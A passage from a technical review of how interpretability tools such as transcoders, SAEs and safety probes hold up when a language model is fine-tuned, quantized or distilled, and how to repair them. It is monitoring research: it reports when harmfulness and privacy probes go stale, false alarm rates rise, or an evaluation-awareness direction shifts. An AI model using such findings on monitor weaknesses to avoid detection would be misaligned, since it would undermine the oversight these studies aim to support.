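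The hybrid's results probably overstate what a typical user would lose. A transcoder in one layer replaces only one MLP, and an ordinary chat model may have changed less than a model trained on 800,000 reasoning samples. Hu and colleagues studied only this pair.

### Adapters for the missing part

The "adapters" in the table are transcoders for the second part of the error. In each layer, Hu and colleagues kept the base MLP frozen and trained a small transcoder T beside it so that

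MLP(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP′(x)

Each T has 8,192 latents, for a total of about 229,000 across the 28 layers. Training used 50,000 reasoning transcripts, about 380 million tokens. The loss penalized differences from the reasoning model in both the final predictions and the residual stream, and included an L1 term for sparsity.

The sparsest version had an L0 of 0.1 per layer, so on average about three latents were active per token in the whole network. Adding these latents to the base MLPs cut the next-token error from 28.5% to 13.6%. The best version came close to the 8.5% that Hu and colleagues reached by retraining the hybrid's MLPs directly, with no sparsity limit. They expected some error to remain in any case, because their transcripts came from a different reasoning model, QwQ-32B. Adapters typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning, and the answers were as long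 as the reasoning model's.

Since the training rewards correct final predictions, adapters in later layers could in principle have learned to make up for errors in earlier ones. Hu and colleagues tested this by using the adapters in only some layers and the real fine-tuned MLPs in the rest. The predictions were always closer to the reasoning model's than when every layer used an adapter, so the adapters don't seem to rely on cancelling each other's errors.

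They then traced why the model writes "Wait" after reaching a correct answer of 70 in an AIME problem. The main causes were adapter latents that directly promote such words, helped by latents that fire on the prompt's formatting tokens. The answer itself had no noticeable influence, and no adapter latent seemed to be checking it. Base transcoders would have left these adapter latents' contributions in error nodes. The other inputs to the "Wait" latents came from the tokens through the base model's own computation, so a base transcoder might still describe much of what leads up to "Wait" but miss the step that produces it.

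Interventions support this account. Hu and colleagues identified 5,623 latents of these two kinds, about 2.4% of the total. Removing them lowered the rate of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and more than halved the length of the answers. Accuracy stayed the same on three benchmarks but fell from 26% to 20% on the AIME. Adding only these latents to the hybrid raised its rate of "wait" from nearly zero to 8.2 per thousand tokens. Changing 50,000 random latents had less effect than changing these.

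Someone looking at what the MLPs respond to could easily have missed the change. A language model acting as judge classified about 3% of MLP neurons as specific to reasoning in both the base model and the reasoning model. It classified 8.6% of adapter latents as specific to reasoning, 48% as general language and 37% as technical content.

Adapters can also receive activations unlike those they were trained on. Hu and colleagues tried to suppress the hesitation latents in the reasoning model itself by subtracting their contributions. Subtracting the full contributions made the output incoherent, possibly because the adapters' encoders were receiving such unfamiliar activations. Subtracting half shortened the answers but slightly reduced accuracy. The adapters also don't cover changes to attention.

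### Transcoders trained on tuned models

Some researchers avoid the problem by training transcoders on the tuned model from the start. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2026). They trained one transcoder per layer, each with 131,072 latents, for four passes over 10 billion tokens of web text on 32 H200 GPUs. Each activation has 4,096 entries, so the encoder and decoder of one transcoder have about 1.07 billion weights. The transcoders for all 32 layers have about 34 billion, more than four times as many as the model. The training loss mostly stopped falling after about 4,000 steps, so a shorter run might have done nearly as well.

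Zhao and colleagues also compared two sets of transcoders, both trained on the instruction-tuned model. The first set, which they call "base", had only the first round of training, and the second was trained further on chats. With each set, they built attribution graphs for the model's reasoning steps and trained a classifier to detect wrong steps from the shape of the graphs. With the further training, AUROC went from 0.759 to 0.760 on logic problems, from 0.925 to 0.914 on arithmetic and from 0.702 to 0.720 on word problems. This suggests that the training text mattered little for this task, but the comparison doesn't test whether transcoders trained on a base model would work on the instruction-tuned model.

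For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues at Google use less compute by starting with the base model's transcoders and training them further on answers that the tuned model wrote. They cite the earlier finding that SAEs transfer from base to chat models as a reason to start there. The further training matters more for transcoders than that finding suggests, because a transcoder can learn how the MLP has changed only from the tuned MLP's outputs.

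### No direct test yet

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparison of how well transcoders trained on a base model and transcoders trained on its fine-tuned version describe the fine-tuned model. People do use base-model transcoders on fine-tuned models. For example, the *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI lists a demonstration that traces circuits in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B with transcoders from the base model, but it gives no figures for their accuracy on the tuned model. The original Gemma Scope has transcoders only for the base version of Gemma 2 2B.

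The good results for base SAEs on chat models don't show whether base transcoders also transfer, because none of them tests whether an MLP still computes the same function after fine-tuning. Gemma 3 would be convenient for testing this, because transcoders have been published for both the base and fine-tuned models. One could run both sets of transcoders on the fine-tuned model with the same chats, leave out the error nodes, and compare the added loss at equal L0.

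## Do probes keep working after the model is updated?

Researchers have tested frozen probes on updated models far more often than frozen transcoders. Two probe results from 2026 seem to contradict each other, but both can be true, mainly because the probes detected different things and read different tokens. In Duan's benchmark, fine-tuning lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 for 45% of the probes. Tsatsos applied harmfulness probes to much more heavily fine-tuned models and found almost no loss.

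### Duan's benchmark

Duan used two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and trained probes for four properties:

- harmfulness, using prompts from the moderation dataset WildGuardMix
- privacy, meaning whether a text contains personal information
- high stakes, using synthetic prompts that put the same topics in high-stakes and low-stakes situations
- refusal, using XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and of safe ones with the same alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process

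Duan put the prompts in chat format. At each of six layers, Duan trained five probes on different samples of the training prompts, then froze the probes.

Duan updated the models in twelve ways. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's weights (and in one case also its activations) with fewer bits. Three used LoRA fine-tuning, which keeps the original weights and learns a small correction to them. One LoRA was trained on general instructions, one on safety data, and one on examples of rewriting text to remove personal information. Three more merged these corrections into the weights. The last, QLoRA, trained a safety correction on top of a 4-bit version of the model. Some quantized versions existed only for Qwen, leaving 2,520 combinations of model, property, update, layer and probe.

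A probe counts as stale if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 (a "big drop") or ends up below 0.70 (an "operational failure"). All the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.75 before the update.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit and 4-bit quantization (bitsandbytes) | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization (GPTQ, AWQ) | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
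| Quantization of weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The LoRA and merged LoRA rows agree because merging hardly changes what the model computes, so the merged rows add little new evidence about fine-tuning. Duan included them to check that the damage came from the training and not from the way the model runs. The 1,680 fine-tuning results come from only eight training runs, four per model, each measured with many probes. Repeating the safety LoRA with three random seeds changed the median loss by at most 0.024, so the safety LoRA result doesn't depend on the choice of one seed.

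Duan's QLoRA results cover only safety training, while the LoRA results average over general, safety and privacy training. Duan describes QLoRA as especially damaging, but safety data may do more harm to these probes than the other two kinds. A fair test would compare QLoRA only with the LoRA results for safety training.

### Quantization does little to the ranking

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found the same difference on Qwen2.5 7B. Quantization changed the AUROC of ordinary probes by less than half a percentage point, while safety fine-tuning lowered it much more. Duan's explanation is that quantization methods, unlike fine-tuning, aim to preserve a model's outputs, and this seems to keep the activations nearly unchanged too.

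These results concern AUROC, though, and Duan doesn't report how many benign prompts a frozen threshold flags after quantization. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study of pruning, another form of compression, in which a harmfulness probe flagged fewer prompts at its old threshold. A stable AUROC also didn't guarantee that the compressed model still refused harmful requests, so a probe may still detect a harmful prompt that the model no longer refuses.

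### Privacy probes lost the most

The four properties differed about as much as the updates did. These figures from Duan combine all twelve updates, including quantization:

| Property | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at 1% false alarms | Big drops | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | −0.067 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −0.100 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
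| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −0.117 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | −0.033 | 7.9% | 0% |

Fine-tuning caused a big drop in at least 344 of the 420 privacy probe results (82%). This lower bound assumes that all 16 big drops caused by quantization in the whole benchmark were in privacy probes. Privacy probes also started closer to the 0.70 limit, which partly explains the share that fell below it. Before the update, a typical privacy probe was only 0.15 above the limit, compared with 0.29 for a typical refusal probe.

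Recall at 1% false alarms is the share of positive examples a probe catches when its threshold flags 1% of the negatives. For high-stakes prompts, it fell by a median of 12 percentage points, although AUROC fell by only 0.014.

The subject of the fine-tuning data is an unreliable guide to which probes will fail. Duan reports that tuning on privacy data did the most damage to privacy probes. However, in a later experiment with three of the updates, privacy probes lost between 0.13 and 0.15 under every one, including safety tuning, so training on privacy can't be the main reason they failed. The subject was a better guide for harmfulness probes, which lost mostly after safety tuning and only 0.017 after privacy tuning, but not for refusal probes, which safety tuning hardly affected.

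### Predicting staleness and repairing it

Duan also tried to predict which probes would work less well after an update, without running the updated model. The predictors used the kind of update, the property being probed, the layer, and measurements on the original model, such as the probe's AUROC and the distance between the two classes.

To test the predictors on unfamiliar updates, Duan left out one family of updates, trained on the rest and predicted the losses in the missing family. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For an unfamiliar model, the predictors barely improved on the averages (0.67 compared with 0.64). The study had only two models, so for this test the predictors were trained on just one.

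The predictions are most useful for deciding which probes to test first. When only 30% of the probes could be rechecked, choosing them by predicted risk found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the alternatives did. But the predictors have to be trained on drops measured after earlier updates, so a team that has never tested its probes can't use the predictors right away.

Refitting the probes recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. Duan also repaired probes without labels, by running the same prompts through the old and new models and fitting a map A from the new activations to the old ones. The frozen probe h is then applied to the mapped activation, which gives the output h(A·φ_M′(x)).

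In a test of 216 combinations, 111 probes needed repair, and the map repaired all of them. The standard for success was lenient, requiring a probe only to recover half of its loss or get back above 0.70, but the averages were close to complete recovery. Privacy probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update, and harmfulness probes to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951. When Duan shuffled the pairs of activations before fitting, the map made the probes much worse, so the improvement depended on matching each prompt's old and new activations.

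### Reinforcement learning on code

The probe whose score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* had to identify which word the prompt had paired with a given name, a task like the one in *Legible Failures*. It read the last token of the question at the end of the prompt and chose among 25 candidate words. The model was a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 trained with reinforcement learning on code directly after pretraining.

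The results are accuracies, so the loss of 0.15 isn't comparable with a loss of 0.15 in AUROC. A probe with 25 possible answers outputs the one with the highest score. If training shifts every activation by the same vector, some answers' scores rise more than others', and the wrong word can end up with the highest score. The same shift doesn't change a two-class probe's AUROC. Adjusting only the 25 offsets might therefore recover some of the lost accuracy.

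The refitted probe's fall to 0.792 suggests that the later models also stored the pairs in a less readable form. The model's own accuracy on ten pairs fell from 0.59 to 0.51. But refitted probes showed no clear decline in another measurement on the same training run, so the evidence that information was lost is weak. The frozen probe, however, declined more than the refitted one, and its decline grew at every checkpoint.

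Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. In a preliminary test, Tsatsos applied harmfulness probes from four base models to versions trained only with reinforcement learning, mostly from a project called SimpleRL-Zoo. The AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Those models' activations had barely changed, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to the base model's, so almost any probe would have kept working. Tsatsos therefore left these models out of the main study.

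### Probes that survived distillation

The main study used models that had changed much more. Tsatsos trained harmfulness probes on four base models and applied each probe to two successors of its base model: the developer's instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on 800,000 samples from R1. One of these base-successor pairs was the Qwen pair that Hu and colleagues studied with transcoder adapters.

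The probes learned from XSTest's 450 prompts, and Tsatsos always tested them on types of prompts left out of their training. The models received the prompts as raw text, with no chat template, and the probes read the average activation over the last eight tokens. These are the AUROCs:

| Base model | Probe on base | Frozen, distilled | Refitted, distilled | Frozen, instruction-tuned | Refitted, instruction-tuned |
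|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The frozen probes did about as well on the successors as on their own models. The study used too few prompts to rule out a moderate loss. For example, the 95% interval for the distilled Qwen 7B extends to a loss of 0.045. But the results were similar for all four models, and also on prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, where the changes ranged from a loss of 0.015 to a gain of 0.053.

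The refitted probes did better than the frozen ones in all eight comparisons, so the frozen probes did lose some of their ability to separate safe from unsafe prompts. The loss is hard to see because the successors separated these prompts more clearly than the base models did. For Llama, converting the AUROCs to separations in standard deviations gives 1.88 for the base model, 2.09 for a refitted probe on the distilled model, and 1.79 for the frozen probe on the distilled model. The frozen probe captured only 86% of the separation available in the distilled model, but that separation was 11% larger than the base model's, so the frozen probe still reached 95% of its separation on the base model.

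The direction between safe and unsafe prompts turned by 30° to 35° in the distilled models. Under the simplest assumptions, a frozen probe would keep 82% to 86% of the separation available in the new model, but the actual probes kept 88% to 98%. Tsatsos attributes the difference to part of the turn going into directions the probes don't read. Directions unrelated to safety, such as the difference between long and short prompts, turned by similar amounts, so distillation seems to have moved the activations generally, with no particular effect on harmfulness.

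The update hardly changed how well the probes ranked prompts, as measured by AUROC, but it raised their false alarm rate at the default threshold. At that threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. Someone who used these probes to block requests would have blocked more harmless ones after the update.

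### The text's own tokens and the answer's

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, probed six base models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo and Apertus families and their post-trained versions. Each prompt contained a German text, followed by a question about whether a human or an AI had written it. One set of probes took as input the average activation over the text's tokens, and another took the activation at the prompt's last token, from which the model produces its answer.

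Laubrock trained probes on the base model and tested them on the post-trained model, and also did the reverse. The loss from switching models is the difference in d′ between these probes and probes trained and tested on the same model, where d′ is the separation between the two classes in standard deviations.

For probes on the text's tokens, the average loss in d′ was at most 0.15 at any depth. For probes on the last token, it was between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network. A probe with a d′ of 2.5 has an AUROC of 0.96. Its AUROC would fall to 0.95 if it lost 0.15 of d′, to 0.90 if it lost 0.7, and to 0.66 if it lost 1.9.

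The likely reason is that a token's activation can depend only on the tokens before it. The text comes before the question, so the activations on its tokens mainly represent the text. The activation on the last token has to combine the text with the question to produce an answer, and post-training is meant to change how the model answers.

Laubrock swapped activations between the base version of Apertus and the version after supervised fine-tuning, its first stage of post-training. On one set of texts, the base model's answers had a d′ of 0.43, where 0 is chance, and the tuned model's answers were at chance. Halfway through the network, giving the tuned model the base model's activations for the text left its answers near chance (−0.11). Giving it the base model's activations for the tokens after the text raised its d′ to 0.41, close to the base model's.

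The result for the text's tokens has two limits. Many of those probes already had the highest score the test could measure, where small losses don't show. The short chat messages were the main exception, with a largest loss of 0.16, so the conclusion depends mostly on them. Laubrock also standardized each model's activations with that model's own averages and spreads, which removes constant shifts and changes of scale. A fully frozen probe would keep the old model's values and could lose more.

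Fine-tuning can also change how a model represents the text itself. Several base models were poor at judging negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and fine-tuning fixed this. In OLMo 2, putting the tuned model's activations for the statement into layer 12 of the base model produced 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, the tokens after the statement mattered much more.

Laubrock trained a truth probe on plain statements and applied it to negated ones in the same model. In the base version of Apertus, the probe ranked false negated statements above true ones, with a d′ of −1.43. The same procedure on the fine-tuned version gave +3.05. The probe was close to perfect on plain statements in both versions, so testing it only on those would not have revealed this difference.

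### The results side by side

In this table, a negative loss is a gain. Laubrock's losses for frozen probes are relative to a probe trained on the model being tested, and the other losses are relative to the original probe on the original model.

| Study | Update | Property | Tokens read | Measure | Loss, frozen probe | Loss, refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan | Quantization | Four safety-related properties | Last token, chat format | AUROC | 0.002 to 0.006 (medians) | not given |
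| Duan | LoRA | The same four | Last token, chat format | AUROC | 0.037 (median) | almost none |
| *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* | Reinforcement learning on code | Which word goes with a name | Last token of the question | Accuracy | 0.150 | 0.072 |
| Tsatsos | Distillation | Harmfulness | Last eight tokens, raw text | AUROC | −0.010 to 0.011 | −0.026 to −0.003 |
| Tsatsos | Instruction tuning | Harmfulness | Last eight tokens, raw text | AUROC | −0.027 to 0.006 | −0.052 to −0.016 |
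| Laubrock | Post-training | Human or AI author | Whole text, averaged | d′ | at most 0.15 on average | not given |
| Laubrock | Post-training | Human or AI author | Last token | d′ | 0.7 to 1.9 in upper layers | −0.43 to 0.90 |
| Shire and Kim | Public model releases | Harmfulness | Whole prompt, averaged | AUROC | −0.005 to 0.006 | about the same as frozen |

Refitted probes usually did well. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that truth probes trained on post-trained versions of OLMo 3 made fewer errors than probes trained on the base model, regardless of the number of labelled examples. Laubrock's last-token probes are the main exception. In four of the six model families, these probes detected authorship less well after post-training, even when refitted, on at least one set of texts, so some of that information had become harder to read from the last token, where the answer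 forms.

### Does the measure explain the disagreement?

Duan and Tsatsos both used AUROC, so the choice of measure can't explain why they disagree. It does affect whether a probe counts as having survived. Shire and Kim applied Duan's criteria to their 18 comparisons and found no stale probes. Yet at a threshold meant to flag 1% of benign prompts, the false alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in another.

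Testing more layers didn't help the AUROC criteria much. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, they caught about 2% of the cases in which the false alarm rate had doubled or halved. A check that estimated the new false alarm rate from the average and spread of benign scores caught 92% of those cases, and it correctly cleared 90% of the cases without such a change. It used stored benign prompts and needed no new labels.

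### Does the training explain it?

Heavier training did not do more damage in these two studies. Tsatsos found smaller losses than Duan, even though Tsatsos's distillation on 800,000 samples is a much bigger change than Duan's small LoRA.

The kind of training data has a clearer effect, at least on thresholds. In Shire and Kim's LoRA runs on Mistral 7B, the false alarm rate at the worst layer after 25 steps was 1.6 times its target when training on general instructions and 21 times its target when training on safety data from PKU-SafeRLHF. After 100 steps on the same safety data, the rate had fallen to about 10 times the target. AUROC at the probe's chosen layer did not fall enough, on average, to make the probe stale in any of their nine LoRA runs.

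How much a probe's direction changes also depends on the stage of training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probes that detect whether a model represents its prompt as a test, at successive stages of OLMo's training. The probes from the three post-trained stages had nearly the same direction, with cosines of at least 0.998. Their cosine with the base model's probe was 0.72 (about 44°) for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 (about 34°) for the 32-billion-parameter model. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage after pretraining, therefore caused nearly all of the change in direction.

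Shire and Kim's results for OLMo 2 follow the same pattern. The false alarm rate rose almost sixfold from the base model to the first fine-tuned version and hardly changed in the next two stages. But the first step also introduced the chat template, which may account for some of the rise. The starting stage can't explain the disagreement over AUROC either, because Duan found large losses even when starting from models that had finished post-training, while Tsatsos started from base models and didn't.

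### The property explains much of it

Despite their different names, Tsatsos's harmfulness probes and Duan's refusal probes both learned to separate safe from unsafe XSTest prompts. Refusal was the most stable of Duan's four properties, with a median loss of 0.005 and no operational failures. The two studies therefore roughly agree on this kind of prompt, and most of the apparent conflict comes from comparing Tsatsos's probes with Duan's averages over other properties.

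The geometry of the activations can explain why one update ruins a privacy probe and spares a harmfulness probe. Suppose both probes separate their classes by 2 standard deviations, which gives each an AUROC of 0.92. Along the harmfulness probe, the class averages are 2 units apart and the spread within each class is 1. Along the privacy probe, they are only 0.4 apart and the spread is 0.2. Fine-tuning then mixes a little of an unrelated feature, such as the topic of the text, into both directions, which adds variation with a spread of 0.3:

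- harmfulness: the spread grows to √(1² + 0.3²) ≈ 1.04, and AUROC falls to 0.91
- privacy: the spread grows to √(0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.36, and AUROC falls to 0.78

The activation still contains the privacy information. If the topic can be read elsewhere in the activation, a refitted probe can subtract the topic's effect, and so can a map fitted on paired activations. The example is therefore also consistent with the near-complete recovery that Duan found. Duan suggests a similar cause, which is that narrow properties such as the presence of personal details may lie along directions in which activations vary little. Duan did not measure those directions.

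### The position and the fit of the probe matter too

The property can't fully explain the results, because Duan's harmfulness probes degraded much more than Shire and Kim's. Both studies used prompts from WildGuardMix, but performance dropped sharply in 36% of Duan's results and in none of Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons. Choosing a good layer wasn't the main reason for Shire and Kim's better results either, since only two of their 156 combinations of update and layer had a stale probe.

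The probes in the two studies read different tokens. Duan's used the last token of the chat prompt, where the model is about to answer, and Shire and Kim's averaged over the whole prompt or the user's message. Laubrock's results suggest that this could make a large difference. Tsatsos's probes, which kept working, also read mostly the prompt's own words, because no chat template followed the prompts. The probe whose performance declined during reinforcement learning read the last token of a question.

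To check whether the last prompt token was responsible for the loss, Duan tested probes on the model's responses in 12 cases. These probes lost 0.082, compared with 0.030 for the probes on prompts. This rules out a problem specific to one token, but is consistent with post-training mostly changing the activations from which the model answers.

Differences in how the probes were trained may also have contributed. Shire and Kim trained each probe on 3,200 prompts with strong regularization, which keeps a probe's weights small, while Duan had at most about 600 prompts per probe. When Shire and Kim used the much weaker default regularization, the largest loss of AUROC at any layer rose from 0.106 to 0.157. With few examples and weak regularization, a probe can put weight on directions that barely help on the original model, and an update that shifts activations along any of these directions can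 change the probe's score.

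## Can a mismatched tool be repaired or moved to another model?

Researchers can repair many mismatched tools without labelled data if the new activations still contain what the tool should detect. The easiest repairs change a few numbers. Repairs that take more work translate the new activations into the old coordinates or train the tool further. Similar methods can move a tool to a different model, but less reliably.

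### Resetting the threshold, center and scale

A probe that still ranks prompts well only needs a new threshold. Shire and Kim describe two ways to set it. The first scores 1,000 stored benign prompts on the updated model and sets the threshold to flag 1% of them. The second, quantile transfer, can be used even if nobody has labeled which prompts are benign. It runs 1,000 prompts from ordinary traffic through both versions of the model. If 15 scored above the old threshold on the old model, the new threshold is set so that 15 score above it on the updated model.

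Some probes standardize their input. For these, one can recompute the averages and standard deviations on the new activations while keeping w, b and the threshold. This removes a constant shift and any stretching of individual entries, but it can't undo a rotation. For example, if an update swaps the contents of two entries, both end up with the right average and spread but the wrong content.

Recentering can shift a probe's scores if the new averages come from a different mix of prompts than the old ones. Suppose benign prompts average 0 along the probe's direction and harmful ones average 4. The overall average is 2 in balanced training data but 0.04 in traffic with 1% harmful prompts. Recentering on traffic would then raise every score by 1.96, even if the update had changed nothing. Computing the old and new averages on the same prompts avoids this.

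An SAE can be recentered and rescaled in the same way, as long as one reverses both steps after decoding. Outlier tokens should be left out of the calculation. If ordinary activations have length 1 and one token in 500 has length 50, these outliers raise the mean squared length from 1 to about 6, so the estimated scale is wrong by a factor of 2.4.

When the mismatch comes from a known scaling constant, as in the double normalization described earlier, rescaling repairs the SAE exactly. Rescaling may do little when the mismatch comes from fine-tuning, as Lieberum and colleagues found with instruction-tuned Gemma 2.

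### Translating new activations into old coordinates

An affine map can also undo rotations and uneven stretching. It estimates the old model's activation from the new model's:

x_old ≈ A·x_new + c

To fit it, one runs the same text through both models and records the two activations at each token. Least squares then finds the matrix A and vector c that minimize the average of ‖A·x_new + c − x_old‖². The solution is

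A = Cov(x_old, x_new) · Cov(x_new)⁻¹

c = mean(x_old) − A · mean(x_new)

Fitting the map A requires no labels, but it does require a fair number of activation pairs and either the old model or stored activations from it. If activations have 2,304 entries, each row of A has 2,304 weights, so with fewer pairs than that, the map can fit its training text perfectly and fail on other text. Ridge regression reduces this risk by penalizing large weights. For a probe that reads only the last token of a prompt, each prompt gives one suitable pair.

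The map doesn't have to run as a separate step, because one can build it into the probe:

w·(A·x_new + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·x_new + (b + w·c)

The earlier probe, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1, gave a positive example at (2, 1) a score of 2 and a negative example at (1, 2) a score of −1. If an update rotates every activation by 90° counterclockwise and then adds (1, 1), the two examples move to (0, 3) and (−1, 2). The rewritten probe has weights (1, 2) and offset −4, and it gives the examples their original scores. With the new weights but the old offset, the scores would be 5 and 2, and the probe would classify both examples as positive. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) therefore always transforms the weights and the offset together when it moves a classifier between networks.

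To repair a single probe, one can train a linear regression to predict the old probe's scores from the new activations. With least squares, this gives the same result as fitting the whole matrix. Because the repaired probe is trained to imitate the old one, it copies the old probe's mistakes and doesn't learn to use any new differences between the classes.

Its scores will also vary less than the originals unless the regression predicts them perfectly. If the regression explains 81% of the variance in the benign scores, their standard deviation shrinks by 10%. A threshold that flagged 1% of benign prompts would then flag only about 0.5%, so it makes sense to reset the threshold after fitting a map.

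### How much a map recovers

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* tested affine maps on models with at most 160 million parameters. In its drift experiment, described earlier, probes fell almost to chance in all three training runs. Probes also failed in all six pairings when moved between models that differed only in their random seed. In all nine cases, an affine map fitted on about 7,000 unlabelled pairs of activations restored the probes to native performance.

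The study then tested restricted maps on two of the seed pairs and one of the further-trained models. A pure rotation achieved only about half of full recovery. Maps of rank 1 or 4, which can act on only one or four independent directions, recovered almost nothing. Nearly full recovery required non-orthogonal changes of rank 16 to 64. The drift was therefore too complex for a rotation or a map of very low rank to correct, but far simpler than an arbitrary change to every dimension.

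Duan's repairs of stale probes showed that affine maps also work on larger models. Duan doesn't specify how the map was fitted, so Shire and Kim's repairs included both ridge regression and Procrustes alignment, which allows only a rotation.

Another method, CORAL, matches the covariance of the new activations to that of the old ones. It doesn't need paired activations, so one could use different text for each model. However, covariance alone doesn't determine which new direction corresponds to which old one. If two independent features with equal variance swap directions, the covariance stays the same, so CORAL doesn't undo the swap.

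No map can restore information that the model has stopped representing. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes a small Pythia model trained with an extra loss that kept 64 common words easy to read from its activations. Freshly trained probes detected these words with an AUROC of about 0.99. After 250 training steps without the loss, new probes reached only about 0.84, and after 2,000 steps about 0.80, close to the 0.78 of a model that never had the loss. In such a case, one has to change the model's training rather than the probe, and here applying the loss at every tenth step kept most of the benefit.

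An accurate map can also make a probe misleading, because it estimates the activation the old model would have computed. This is harmless if the probe detects a property of the text, such as whether a request is dangerous. But suppose the probe predicts whether the model will refuse, and fine-tuning has made the model comply instead. The map would turn the new activation into that of a model about to refuse, so the probe would predict a refusal even though the new model complies. Duan's refusal probes learned to separate safe from unsafe prompts, so their successful repair doesn't test this case.

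### Training an old SAE further

A few million more tokens of training can be enough to adapt an SAE to a fine-tuned model. A 2024 study of base SAEs on chat models continued training its Mistral SAE on 5 million activations from the chat model. The adapted SAE then roughly matched the reconstruction quality of a chat SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, and used fewer latents per token. This comparison included the outlier tokens that the unadapted SAE had failed on.

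The further training used 1/160 of the data needed to train from scratch but about a tenth as many steps (20,000 instead of 195,000), because its batches held 256 activations instead of 4,096. The researchers had not tuned the settings, so other settings may work better.

The adaptation experiment didn't test whether the adapted latents were still interpretable or kept their old meanings. It also used web text from the Pile for both training and testing, so the result shows adaptation to a new model but not to conversations. The 5 million tokens of further training may be too few for rare concepts. A concept that appears once in 10,000 tokens would occur about 500 times in that training, compared with 80,000 times in a full run.

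To decide whether further training is worthwhile, one needs to know how much of the error it could remove. Gupte and colleagues define a staleness penalty as the frozen autoencoder's error minus the error of one ideally adapted to the new activations. For their simplified linear autoencoder, which keeps k directions and discards the rest, it is

S = tr[(P_new − P_old) Σ_new]

where Σ_new is the covariance of the new activations, P_old projects onto the old k directions, and P_new projects onto the best k directions for the new activations. The trace measures how much more variance the best directions capture.

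Suppose the new activations have variances of 10, 6 and 1 along three perpendicular directions, and the autoencoder can keep two of them. The old autoencoder keeps the first and third, so its error is 6. An adapted one would keep the first and second, so its error would be 1. The penalty for using the old one is therefore 5. If the best possible error were 5.5 instead of 1, retraining would hardly help, even though the old autoencoder's error would still be 6.

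A real SAE has no such formula, but a short trial of further training gives a rough estimate. The trial should use the hook point of interest, because the benefit can vary between hook points. On the pruned Gemma 2 2B described earlier, new SAEs helped much more with MLP outputs than with the residual stream.

If fine-tuning has changed the MLP itself, a transcoder needs further training on the new outputs, or adapters like those of Hu and colleagues.

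### Stitching two models together

Different models usually have activations of different lengths, and their layers don't line up. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) connected three pairs of models, each from a single family. They chose a layer in the smaller model, found the layer in the larger one whose activations were most linearly related to it, and trained two affine maps:

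x_large ≈ U·x_small + u

x_small ≈ D·x_large + d

Training also encouraged the maps to undo each other. To use a small model's SAE on the large model, one maps the activation down, applies the SAE, and maps the reconstruction back up. All the added steps are affine, so they merge into the SAE's own weights:

- encoder weights: W_enc·D
- encoder bias: b_enc + W_enc·d
- decoder weights: U·W_dec
- decoder bias: U·b_dec + u

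This wouldn't work for an SAE that normalizes each activation separately, because the division isn't affine. Chen and colleagues therefore trained their own SAEs for GPT-2.

The transferred SAEs performed much worse on the large models than the originals did on the small ones:

| Models | Unexplained variance, original | Unexplained variance, transferred | Added loss, original | Added loss, transferred |
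|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M to 160M | 17% | 52% | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 11% | 39% | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 21% | 42% | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Part of the problem is that activations have 2,304 dimensions in Gemma 2 2B but 3,584 in the 9B model. Whichever map is used, the transferred SAE's latents can span at most 2,304 dimensions, which leaves more than a third of the larger model's dimensions uncovered.

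The transferred SAEs were more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia 160M, an SAE that started from the transferred weights reached an explained variance of around 90% with 30% to 50% less compute than one trained from scratch. Fitting the two maps added about 1% to the compute of a full run. However, dead latents in the small SAE tended to stay dead in the large one, and for small dictionaries the method could use more compute than it saved.

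It also saves computation only if the small SAE already exists or is useful for other reasons. By Chen and colleagues' estimates, a full training run took 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations for the small Pythia model's SAE and 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for the large one's. Halving the large SAE's training would save 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, which is less than the small SAE took to train.

### Which features moved well?

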